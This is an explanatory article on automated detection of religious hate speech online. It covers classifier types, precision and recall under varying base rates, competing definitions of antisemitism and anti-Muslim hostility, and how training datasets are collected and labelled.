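# Automated detection of hate speech against religious groups online

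## What does a hate speech detector do, and how is it scored?

A hate speech detector is a program that classifies the text of a post, usually as "hateful" or "not hateful". Religious hate speech attacks, dehumanises or incites against people because of their real or supposed religion. It does not include criticism of a belief, although people disagree about where such criticism becomes hate speech. Most detectors cover hatred of many kinds of group, while others cover only one target, such as Jews or Muslims. Jahan and Oussalah (2021), in *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing*, collected platform definitions of hate speech from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, all of which included religion. Platforms use detectors to moderate posts, researchers to measure how much hatred circulates, and civil society groups to monitor who spreads it. All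 of them need automation because there are too many posts for people to check by hand, as Das, Dutta and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*.

The simplest detectors search each post for words and phrases from a list, called a lexicon, which sometimes gives them weights. Trained classifiers came next. People label a collection of posts, and a statistical method such as naive Bayes or a support vector machine uses the labels to estimate how strongly each word indicates hatred. Neural networks later replaced many of these classifiers because they can use the order and context of words. They include encoder models such as BERT, which turn a text into numbers and predict the class from those. The newest detectors are large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can classify a post when given written instructions. If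 the instructions include no labelled examples, the classification is called "zero-shot". Older methods are still used alongside newer ones. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (Wiedemann and Wehrend, 2026) used an LLM to count antisemitic posts but a keyword list to gather the posts, so the LLM did not classify any post that contained none of the keywords.

### From a post to a decision

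Suppose someone comments under a news story about a new mosque that "these people" should be driven out of town. The comment contains no slur, so a plain lexicon would probably miss it. A trained classifier turns the words into numbers, combines them and returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.83. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags posts that score above it. It would flag this comment at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. The scores rank posts from least to most suspect, but a score of 0.83 means that 83 of every 100 comments with that score are hateful only if the developers have calibrated the scores against labelled posts.

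The operator decides what happens to flagged text. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a comment system that used scores from Perspective API, a Google service that rates text for toxicity. A commenter whose text scored above a threshold, set at 0.8 by default, got a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scored too high, the system held it for a moderator. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists letting readers filter what they see as a use for the scores.

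Large platforms treat a post differently depending on how certain the detector is. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post when it is nearly certain of a violation. Less certain cases go to human reviewers, ordered by how far the post is spreading, how severe it is and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one program that predicts whether a post is hate speech and another that chooses whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. Posts also enter the review queue through user reports, according to the summary of Meta's practice in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024).

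Researchers use detectors to count hateful posts, without acting on the posts themselves. Wiedemann and Wehrend applied their LLM to 125,718 German-language posts about Jews or Israel, from the three months before and the three months after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The model had 26 categories of antisemitism, and a post was counted if it matched at least one. There was no numerical score or threshold, so the wording of the instructions determined how strict the detector was. The model flagged about 1.7% of the Facebook posts and 15.9% of the Telegram posts.

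Monitoring groups want to know about accounts and themes as well as totals. For *Antisemitism across the extremes*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Rose, Barth and Rai (2025) used LLM classifiers on more than 1,000 accounts and channels that analysts had already identified as violent extremist, and found over 150,000 antisemitic posts in six months. For a separate monthly series, ISD's *How the briefings are made* sets a minimum of ten flagged posts to list an account, or five where coverage is thin. This gives some protection against error that a moderation system acting on single posts lacks, since a single wrong flag is not enough to list an account. Outsiders can seldom check how well the monitors' tools work, because the organisations mostly keep them for their own use, as *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* points out.

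### The scores

Developers of a trained classifier split their labelled posts into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well it classifies new posts. An LLM working from instructions needs no training set for the task, but it still needs a test set. Each test post falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a hateful post that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is a hateful post that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless post that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless post that it does not flag. Human annotators decide which posts count as hateful, so every score below measures agreement with their judgement.

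- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that are hateful.
- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hateful posts that the detector flags.
- **False positive rate** = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that it flags.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.
- **Macro-F1** = (F1 for the hateful class + F1 for the harmless class) / 2.
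- **Accuracy** = (TP + TN) / all posts.
- **ROC AUC** = the probability that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

Raising the threshold normally lowers recall and raises precision, because the detector then flags fewer posts and those it still flags have higher scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, which keeps it close to the lower of the two. ROC AUC covers all thresholds. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from highest to lowest. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

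Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that the name macro-F1 is also used for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same results. Opitz also shows that micro-F1 is the same as accuracy when each post gets exactly one label. This matters for older papers because *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) reports that most studies up to then had published micro-averages, which can mask poor results on the rare hateful class.

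### One detector, two sets of posts

Suppose 1% of the posts in a stream of 1,000,000 are hateful, a share called the base rate. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 8,000 of the 10,000 hateful posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. On a test set of 10,000 posts, half of them hateful, the same detector would flag 4,000 hateful posts and 250 harmless ones.

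| | Stream, 1% hateful | Test set, 50% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged (TP) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Hateful posts missed (FN) | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged (FP) | 49,500 | 250 |
| Harmless posts left alone (TN) | 940,500 | 4,750 |
| Precision | 14% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 87.5% |

Nothing about the detector has changed between the columns. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the general rule. If b is the base rate, then

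precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)).

When b is small, harmless posts so outnumber hateful ones that even a low error rate on the harmless posts can produce more false flags than there are hateful posts.

Accuracy is misleading in the table because it is higher on the stream, where six in seven flags are mistakes. A program that never flagged anything would have an even higher accuracy, 99%. In a real example, Wiedemann and Wehrend's model had an accuracy of 0.968 but an F1 of 0.07 for the category of posts that blame Israel alone for the whole conflict. Only 17 of the roughly 800 test posts belonged to that category, so a model that never assigned it would have had an accuracy of about 0.98.

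The choice of denominator has a similar effect on platform statistics. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave an enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook for a later period, so about one action in eleven was a mistake. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of all content and the second is a share of enforcement actions. Both cover every policy area, with no separate figure for hateful conduct. The enforcement report does give a "proactive rate" for hateful conduct, which is the share of the content acted on that Meta found before any user reported it. This is not recall, because it leaves out hateful posts that nobody found.

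Detection errors also distort counts of hate speech. The detector in the example flags 57,500 posts, or 5.75% of the stream, so a researcher who counted every flagged post as hateful would report nearly six times the true amount. If hate speech then doubled to 2% of posts, the flagged share would rise only to 6.5%, an increase of 13%. A researcher who knows the detector's recall and false positive rate can correct the estimate by subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share and dividing by recall minus the false positive rate. Here that is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true share of 1%. The correction relies on accurate estimates of both rates.

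### Why scores from different test sets do not compare

Published test sets differ widely in their share of hateful posts. *Hate speech detection using static BERT embeddings* (2021) reports 433 hateful texts and 565 others in the ETHOS dataset, and a hateful share of 5.77% in the widely used Davidson dataset. In *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, Chapagain et al. (2025) used MetaHate, which merges 36 datasets and has 1.2 million comments, 20.64% of them labelled hateful. In *Antisemitic Messages?*, Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023) labelled 6,941 tweets containing keywords related to Jewish life and antisemitism, and found 18% of them antisemitic. Hateful posts are rarer in ordinary traffic. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew tweets at random from a single day and found that 0.7% were hateful on average.

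The next table applies the formula to these shares, with recall still at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%. The precision and F1 figures are hypothetical because no one measured them on these collections.

| Collection | Share hateful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | 43% | 92% | 0.86 |
| MetaHate | 21% | 81% | 0.80 |
| Tweets about Jewish life and antisemitism | 18% | 78% | 0.79 |
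| Davidson | 6% | 49% | 0.61 |
| Random tweets | 0.7% | 10% | 0.18 |

These five F1 scores all come from one detector, but a reader who saw them in five papers would think they were ranking five detectors. Macro-F1 has the same problem because it includes the F1 of the hateful class. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that when positives are rare, a few errors on the majority class can change macro-F1 drastically.

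The ranking of two detectors can also reverse when the share of hateful posts changes, as Brabec and colleagues demonstrate. A stricter detector than the one above might have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. On the half-hateful test set, its F1 is lower than the first detector's, at 0.75 against 0.86. On the stream, it flags 6,000 hateful and 4,950 harmless posts, and its F1 is higher, at 0.57 against 0.24. The two could even be the same classifier at different thresholds, so a developer who tunes the threshold on a balanced test set may pick a bad one for live use.

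Some measures do not depend on the base rate. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall on hateful posts and recall on harmless ones, is 87.5% for the first detector in every collection above. ROC AUC is also stable, which is why *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) recommends it. Brabec and colleagues object that when a class is rare, much of the area can come from thresholds nobody would use, where the detector flags a large share of harmless posts. The worked example supports their objection. A smoothly bowed ROC curve through a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% has an area of at least 0.875, yet precision on the stream would be 14%. ROC AUC is useful for comparing how well two models rank the same posts, but precision and recall at the expected base rate are more useful for decisions about deployment.

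Brabec and colleagues therefore advise measuring recall and the false positive rate on whatever test set allows a good estimate, then calculating precision for the base rate of interest. Estimating the false positive rate well takes many harmless test posts. If a detector wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 harmless posts, the true rate could easily be 3 or 8 in 1,000. At 80% recall and a 1% base rate, precision would be 73% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one.

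The calculation also assumes that only the proportions of the classes change between test set and stream, while the posts within each class stay equally hard to classify. Wiedemann and Wehrend's figures show that this assumption can be badly wrong. The precision, recall and accuracy they report for the model behind their counts imply that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless posts in the test set. On Facebook it flagged fewer than 2% of all posts, rightly or wrongly, so its false positive rate there must have been far lower. The test set probably contained more borderline cases because of how they sampled it. They drew part of it at random and, to make sure that rare categories appeared, chose part of it from posts that LLMs had already marked as candidates.

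## When is speech about a religion hatred of a religious group?

A detector's scores depend on human labels, which in turn depend on the definition of hatred the annotators follow. Most definitions in law and platform policy protect believers, but not their beliefs, from attack. Under such a definition, "Muslims are vermin" is hateful and "the Quran is a bad book" is not. Many posts are harder to classify. For example, "Islam is a cancer" names only the religion, but its author may have meant Muslims, and many readers will take it that way.

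### Believers and beliefs in law and platform policy

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty of 1966, obliges states to prohibit advocacy of religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Hateful opinion alone does not meet this standard. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in Morocco in 2012, explains how strict the standard is. As Faith4Rights (2022) summarizes it, "advocacy" requires an intention to promote hatred publicly, and "incitement" means statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against members of the group. Under the plan, a statement should be a crime only if it passes all six parts of a test: context, the speaker's position, intent, content and form, reach, and the likelihood of harm.

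The Rabat Plan also settled an argument about whether the law should protect religions themselves. According to a thesis by von Kessler, the member states of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference campaigned from the late 1990s for international recognition of "defamation of religion". Some western democracies and human rights organisations opposed them, and the plan was part of the compromise. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), which introduced the plan, says that restrictions should protect people and communities and not shield "belief systems, religions or institutions as such from criticism". It also distinguishes between speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that may justify a civil suit, and speech that is intolerant but calls for no legal sanction.

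The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech (2019) has a much wider working definition than Article 20. It covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion or another part of their identity. It requires neither intent nor a risk of harm. A post calling Hindus stupid would be hate speech under the strategy but almost never a crime under Article 20. Most detectors use a standard closer to the strategy's.

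Platform rules also prohibit much more than incitement. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", for characteristics including religious affiliation. Its more severe tier covers comparing Jews to rats or Muslims to pigs, Holocaust denial, and claims that Jews control the media. The second tier covers insults and calls for exclusion. The severe tier exempts statements about less than half of a group, so it prohibits "most Muslims are terrorists" but not "some Muslims are terrorists". In 2025, X's hateful conduct policy also prohibited attacks on people for their religious affiliation.

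Meta makes one exception to its rule about concepts. It removes attacks on beliefs or practices if they are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination against the people who hold or follow them. Facebook's *Attacks on Concepts v. People* (2021), a set of slides from a policy meeting, lists caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad among the cases that prompted a review of the issue. Reviewers applying the exception consider whether an election or conflict is under way, whether the group has recently suffered violence, and sometimes who is speaking. A classifier that receives only the text of one post has none of this information.

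Policies can also change after detectors have been trained on them. An earlier version of Meta's policy listed "I hate" and "I don't like" among the banned expressions about a protected group. The current list omits both, although the policy's introduction still mentions contempt. A model trained on labels from the earlier version would keep flagging such posts until it was retrained on relabelled data.

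### Two definitions of antisemitism

The main dispute over what counts as antisemitism is about speech on Israel. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted its working definition in 2016. The core text describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward ...". Most of the eleven examples that follow concern Israel. These include holding Jews collectively responsible for Israel's actions, comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis, applying double standards to Israel, and denying Jews self-determination, for instance by calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavour. Under the definition, the examples "could" be antisemitic, depending on context, but criticism of Israel similar to that made of any other country is not.

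Scholars published the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism in 2021 as an alternative. It defines antisemitism as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews, or against Jewish institutions as Jewish. Five of the fifteen accompanying guidelines describe speech about Israel that is antisemitic on its face, and five describe speech about Israel that is not.

Supporters of the IHRA text argue that hostility to Jews now often takes the form of hostility to Israel, and that a definition without examples about Israel would miss it. They also value one standard that dozens of governments share. Critics answer that "double standards" is too vague to apply consistently and that institutions treat the conditional examples as a list of banned opinions. Kenneth Stern, the lead drafter of the text on which IHRA based its definition, has objected to using the definition to police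 speech on university campuses. The declaration's supporters say that it clarifies which political arguments are acceptable. Its opponents reply that it legitimizes campaigns that single out the only Jewish state, and that a competing text weakens a standard already in use.

The table applies both texts to a boycott call and an apartheid comparison, each in two versions. The posts are invented.

| Post | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration |
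|---|---|---|
| "Boycott Israeli goods until the occupation ends" | No example mentions boycotts; antisemitic only if the annotator sees a double standard | Not antisemitic in itself |
| "Boycott Jewish shops until the occupation ends" | Antisemitic, because it holds Jews responsible for Israel | Antisemitic, for the same reason |
| "Israel runs an apartheid regime in the West Bank" | Probably criticism of policy, unless the annotator sees a double standard | Not antisemitic in itself |
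| "Israel is an apartheid project that should never have existed" | Probably antisemitic, under the example on self-determination | Not antisemitic unless the author also denies Jews there the right to live as equals |

The texts agree on the post about Jewish shops and differ most on the last post. The declaration gives an answer for the first and third posts, but under the IHRA text the annotator has to judge whether the author would treat another country the same way. A single post seldom contains evidence of that, so two careful annotators could follow the IHRA text and still label it differently. An LLM given the definition as its instructions would lack the same evidence.

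### Islamophobia, anti-Muslim racism and anti-Muslim hostility

The argument over anti-Muslim hatred is partly about whether it is a kind of racism. In 2018 the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on British Muslims, an informal group of UK legislators, defined Islamophobia as a type of racism that targets "expressions of Muslimness or perceived Muslimness". Supporters of this wording argue that attackers often pick victims by name, skin colour or dress, and treat Muslims as a people with fixed traits. A Sikh man mistaken for a Muslim suffers the same hostility, regardless of his beliefs.

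Opponents object that Islam is a set of ideas which anyone may adopt, reject or mock. "Muslimness" could include practices such as veiling, so a ban on attacking it might also cover criticism of those practices. Noon Post's *Britain's Definition of "Anti-Muslim Hatred"* (2026) reports that critics similarly fear the word "phobia" could make criticism of Islam look like the offence. Boddington (2019), in *The automated speech police*, extended the objection to software, arguing that the concept was subjective and that automating it would make it seem scientifically objective. That is a fair warning about any detector, since a score such as 0.83 does not show which definition was used to produce it.

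Those who favour a racism-based definition reply that racism is about the treatment of people, so a definition that names racism leaves theology open to debate. Meer (2026), in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, treats the claim that such definitions amount to a creeping ban on criticising religion as part of a pattern of "euphemism, avoidance and denial". The distinction between people and theology is easy to apply to "Muslims are vermin" but harder to apply to "the veil oppresses women", which is about a practice and can also be used to demean the women who wear it.

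On 9 March 2026 the British government adopted a definition of its own, after what Reuters' *UK sets new definition of anti-Muslim hostility* (2026) calls years of political deadlock. The UK government's *A Definition of Anti-Muslim Hostility* applies to England and has no legal force. It has three parts:

- intentionally committing, assisting or encouraging criminal acts against Muslims, or people perceived to be Muslim, because of their religion;
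- stereotyping them as a group with fixed negative characteristics, with the intention of encouraging hatred against them;
- unlawful discrimination intended to disadvantage Muslims in public and economic life.

The accompanying text protects criticism, ridicule and insult of Islam. It acknowledges that many people regard anti-Muslim hostility as racism, but keeps race and religion legally distinct. The definition mentions race as one of the things that lead people to assume someone is Muslim, but does not call the hostility racism. Middle East Eye reported that race had been contentious in the government's working group, and incorrectly reported that the definition did not refer to it.

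Critics attacked the definition from both sides. Javed (2026), in *‘Anti-Muslim hostility’ definition falls short, say senior Muslim figures*, reported that groups including the Islamophobia Response Unit would not adopt it because it concentrates on intent and hostility instead of racism. Evangelical Times' *Government publishes controversial ‘Islamophobia’ definition, to the dismay of free speech supporters* (2026) reported fears that it would hinder criticism of Islamic beliefs. The text explicitly protects insulting Islam, so that fear is better founded as a prediction about cautious employers than as a reading of the text. In September, Jeraj (2026), in *No anti-Muslim hostility tsar six months after government pledge*, found that only one of the ten councils and three of the ten National Health Service trusts approached had adopted the definition. Those approached were the ten councils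 and ten trusts with the highest proportion of Muslims in their areas.

This definition would be hard to turn into labels because it requires intent. "Muslims are all liars" is a prejudicial stereotype, but it counts as anti-Muslim hostility only if its author meant to encourage hatred. Annotators would have to guess what the author meant, and a model would then learn from their guesses. Meta's policy treats the same post as an insult about character regardless of intent.

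### Religion, ethnicity, nationality and caste

Both disputes are harder to resolve because religion overlaps with other identities. Jews are a religious community and an ethnic group, and antisemites have often targeted people for Jewish descent whatever their faith. British courts recognise Jews and Sikhs, but not Muslims, as ethnic groups under race discrimination law. A post about "Israelis" also involves nationality, and it may refer to Israel's government, its citizens or Jews in general.

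In India, abuse of Muslims often takes the form of calling them Pakistanis or Bangladeshi infiltrators. A detector that looks for religious terms can miss such a post, and an annotator who has to choose one category may choose nationality. Caste also makes classification harder, because it divides Indian Muslims and Christians as well as Hindus. A caste slur against a Muslim attacks the person's descent, though the same post may attack the religion too. Meta lists caste separately from religion, and one of its examples of a harmful stereotype is referring to Dalits (people from castes once called untouchable) as menial labourers.

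Sunnis and Shia are both Muslim, so labelling hostility between them "anti-Muslim" does not record who is attacking whom. Some Sunnis say "Shia are not real Muslims" as a doctrinal judgement, without wishing anyone harm, but extremists have used the same claim to justify killing. Some abuse of Arab Shia also includes the accusation that they are agents of Iran, which makes it partly about nationality.

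### How one team turned a definition into labels

*Addressing religious hate online* (Ramponi, Testa and colleagues, 2022) presents a labelling scheme for hatred of Christians, Muslims and Jews, and tests detectors on it in English and Italian. It defines religious hate as "indiscriminate negative attitudes or emotions directed at a religion or its ...", adapting a definition of Islamophobia from *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media* (Vidgen and Yasseri, 2020). Because this definition includes attitudes towards a religion itself, as well as its believers, it covers speech that Meta and the British government would generally leave alone.

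An annotator answers up to five questions about each tweet:

1. Is it abusive?
2. Is the target a protected group, an individual, something else such as a government, or nobody in particular?
3. If it is a protected group, is the abuse religious hate, racism, misogyny or another kind?
4. If it is religious hate, is it anti-Christianity, anti-Islam or anti-Judaism?
5. Does it take the form of animosity, derogation and dehumanisation, threatening language or abusive humour?

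"Animosity" covers implicit hatred, including subtle stereotypes and claims that one religion is superior to another. In one English example, the writer asks whether Muhammad and the Quran are not "rather superfluous", given that Christians already had the Bible. Under the British definition, that would be protected criticism of a religion. The anti-Islam label also combines hatred from outside Islam with hatred among Muslims. Its example of a threat is a tweet saying that Ahmadis, a minority Muslim movement, deserve death as apostates. An Arabic dataset by Albadi and colleagues, which Ramponi and colleagues review, instead treats Sunnis and Shia as separate targets.

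The team collected tweets from December 2020 to August 2021 using neutral words such as "Islam", "Jewish" and "Torah", because searching for slurs would have favoured explicit abuse. Three Italian experts labelled 3,000 tweets and could give each more than one label. English-speaking crowd workers labelled 8,000 and had to choose one main category for each, so an attack on Muslims as immigrants could be religious hate or racism but not both. The team dropped English tweets without a clear majority at the main stages, which left 7,028 and removed some of the most disputed cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on religious hate was 0.57 among the Italian experts and 0.84 among the crowd workers. The crowd workers reached only 0.27 on the earlier question of whether a tweet was abusive.

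| | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 3,000 | 7,028 |
| Abusive | 954 (31.8%) | 1,007 (14.3%) |
| Religious hate | 557 (18.6%) | 663 (9.4%) |
| Anti-Christianity | 94 | 219 |
| Anti-Islam | 338 | 265 |
| Anti-Judaism | 143 | 179 |

Animosity, the category whose boundary with criticism is most open to dispute, was the most common form of hate for every religion in both English and Italian, at between 56% and 78% of the hateful tweets. Anti-Islam tweets had the largest share of explicit derogation, 39% in English and 31% in Italian. Anti-Judaism tweets had the largest share of abusive humour, 12% in English and 6% in Italian. Threats never exceeded 5%.

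To test detection, the team split each language's tweets into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had been the test set. The scores below are macro-F1 for separating religious hate from everything else.

| Detector | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Decision tree | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.53 |
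| Support vector classifier | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (multilingual) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| AlBERTo (Italian), BERT (English) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| UmBERTo (Italian), RoBERTa (English) | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The best encoder models did better on the broader task of finding any abuse, scoring 0.76 in Italian and 0.73 in English. XLM-RoBERTa also worked to some extent on a language it had no labelled examples for, scoring 0.60 on Italian after training on English and 0.59 on English after training on Italian. Training on both languages raised the multilingual models' English scores to 0.63, still below RoBERTa's.

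RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder model, performed less well than its macro-F1 of 0.65 suggests. Its average precision, average recall and accuracy together imply that it found about 68% of the English tweets that people had labelled hateful, but that only about 29% of the tweets it flagged had that label. The same calculation for logistic regression gives a similar precision, 31%, but a recall of only 8%.

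### The same comments under two definitions

In *Enhancing Automated Hate Speech Detection*, Aldreabi and Blackburn (2023) had annotators label 2,000 Reddit comments twice, using a different definition of Islamophobia each time. The first was Vidgen and Yasseri's, "indiscriminate negativity against Islam or Muslims". The second removed "Islam or", so it covered only negativity against Muslims. This change cut the number of comments labelled Islamophobic by about half, from 1,022 to 520.

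They then trained three BERT-based classifiers on each set of labels. The best design had an F1 of 0.92 under the broad definition and 0.885 under the narrow one, while another fell from 0.895 to 0.72. These differences are weak evidence that the narrow definition is harder to learn. The researchers had discarded many harmless comments from the second set to balance the classes, leaving 1,229 comments against 2,000 in the first. Each test set was a tenth of its collection, about 200 comments in one and 123 in the other, so a gap of 0.035 could be chance.

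Aldreabi and Blackburn ran the best model for each definition on 200,000 comments containing "Islam" or "Muslim". The total number of flagged comments barely changed, from 51,492 to 49,383, but the number in some forums changed a great deal.

| Forum or group of forums | Flagged, broad definition | Flagged, narrow definition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| exmuslim | 4,284 | 2,997 | −30% |
| atheism | 623 | 390 | −37% |
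| DebateReligion | 373 | 89 | −76% |
| Feminist forums | 114 | 50 | −56% |
| LGBTQ+ forums | 526 | 356 | −32% |

The first three forums account for 1,804 of the net fall of 2,109. A platform that used the broad definition would therefore take more of its action against former Muslims, atheists and people debating religion, even though its overall removal figures would be almost the same.

The researchers conclude that the narrow definition spares legitimate criticism while still catching real hatred. They did not check the flags on the 200,000 comments against human labels, so the claim about sparing criticism is plausible, but the claim about catching hatred is unproven. They also infer that the comments flagged under the narrow definition were more toxic, because the area under the cumulative curve of their Perspective API scores was larger (0.848 against 0.801). But for scores between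 0 and 1, a larger area means a lower average, so these comments had the lower average toxicity score.

A later paper, *Toward Inclusivity*, uses three labels: general discussion of Islam and Muslims, criticism of Islamic teachings and figures, and comments against Muslims. Developers can use data labelled this way with either definition, counting the criticism as hateful or harmless without having the data relabelled. Ramponi and colleagues' scheme does not allow this because its anti-Islam label covers hostility to both the religion and its followers.

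## How are posts collected and labelled to train detectors?

The labelling scheme of Ramponi and colleagues is one of many. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 datasets of hateful, abusive or offensive text in 36 languages. The makers of each dataset had to choose a platform, find posts on it, write instructions for annotators, recruit them and merge their votes into labels. Decisions at each step affect what a detector trained on the data will flag.

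### Finding hateful posts

Of the 135 datasets, 70 contain posts from Twitter, 15 from Facebook, 11 from YouTube, 10 from Reddit and 4 from Gab, a network popular with the far right. The choice of platform strongly affects how much hate speech a dataset contains. *Online antisemitism across platforms* (2021) applied an automated scoring system to random English posts from 2020. The system rated 8.5% of posts on Gab as antisemitic, and 15% of those on 8chan, an anonymous and unmoderated forum.

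Hatred is much rarer on mainstream platforms. Tonneau and colleagues found it in 0.7% of random tweets. At that rate, a team would have to label about 143,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones, which would take over 700,000 judgements with five annotators per tweet. Hatred of a single religion is rarer still. Searching for a relevant word makes the task manageable. In a large English dataset described below, 11% of the tweets found by searching for "Jews" were antisemitic, so a team would have to label about 9,000 of them to find 1,000 antisemitic ones.

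Keyword search is the most common way to collect posts, used for 73 of the 135 datasets. For 26, the makers collected posts from pages or forums that attract hatred, and for 25 they followed particular users. Many teams combined methods.

The words chosen for a keyword search determine which kinds of hatred the dataset contains. Ramponi and colleagues avoided slurs as search terms for this reason, but neutral words also miss some hatred. A search for "Jews", for example, misses posts that blame "globalists" instead. A detector may also learn to treat the search words as signs of hatred.

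Some teams have tried to limit this bias. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, started from 32 million tweets sent over eleven days in 2017. They took 70,000 at random and added a "boosted" sample of 10,000 tweets that each had a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. When they compared 10,000 random tweets with the 10,000 boosted ones, almost half of all the labels were "abusive" or "hateful", but the random tweets accounted for only about 4 percentage points of that share.

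In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues also favoured comments that were likely to be relevant, but gave every comment some chance of selection. Anyone using the data can therefore correct for the sampling when estimating the true share of hateful comments. If hateful-looking comments were ten times as likely to be chosen as neutral ones, each would be given a tenth of the weight of a neutral comment.

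### Instructions and annotators

In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that 71 datasets used an existing definition of what was being labelled, 41 used their own and 23 came with none. They also distinguish between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one standard, such as the IHRA definition, whatever they personally think. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own opinions, so differences between them are part of the result.

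The labels may depend on what annotators can tell apart. Founta and colleagues began with seven labels, including "offensive", "abusive", "aggressive" and "cyberbullying", and tested them on 300 tweets. Annotators kept confusing several of them, so the team dropped "cyberbullying" and merged the other three into "abusive". With the four labels that remained (abusive, hateful, normal and spam), at least four of the five annotators agreed on almost 70% of the trial tweets.

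Some teams train a few experts to label posts, while others pay large numbers of crowd workers through a website. Crowds are cheaper and potentially more varied, but their make-up can be surprising. The tweets in Founta and colleagues' dataset were all in English, yet 48% of the annotators came from Venezuela and under 10% from the United States, and two-thirds were men. These figures are public, but for 78 of the 135 datasets, the creators reported nothing about who the annotators were. Religion is not among the characteristics that Wang and colleagues list as commonly reported.

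### Measuring agreement

If two annotators label the same posts, the simplest measure of consistency is the percentage on which they agree. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people label 100 posts. Both call 36 hateful and 50 harmless. They disagree on the other 14, with each person calling 7 of them hateful. Their observed agreement is 86%. Each person labels 43% of the posts hateful, so if they labelled at random at that rate, they would agree on about 51% of posts (0.43 × 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57). Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

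Kappa falls when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. Both call 3 hateful and 83 harmless, and each flags 7 more that the other does not. They agree on 86% of the posts, but they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.22. *Antisemitic Messages?* gives this sensitivity as one reason to distrust kappa for such data. The low value is still informative, because the annotators agreed on only 3 of the 17 posts that either of them flagged, which would leave a detector very few reliably labelled hateful posts to learn from.

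Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for more than two annotators. Neither measure shows whether the labels are right, since annotators who share a prejudice may agree on wrong labels.

### Four general collections

Researchers often train or test detectors on general hate speech collections in which religion is one target among several. One of the largest, by Founta and colleagues, contains 80,000 tweets. Their definition of hate speech includes attacks based on religion, but they did not record which group each tweet attacked, so users of the collection cannot separate religious hatred from the rest. *HateCheck* (2020) describes a later version with 99,996 tweets, of which 5% were hateful.

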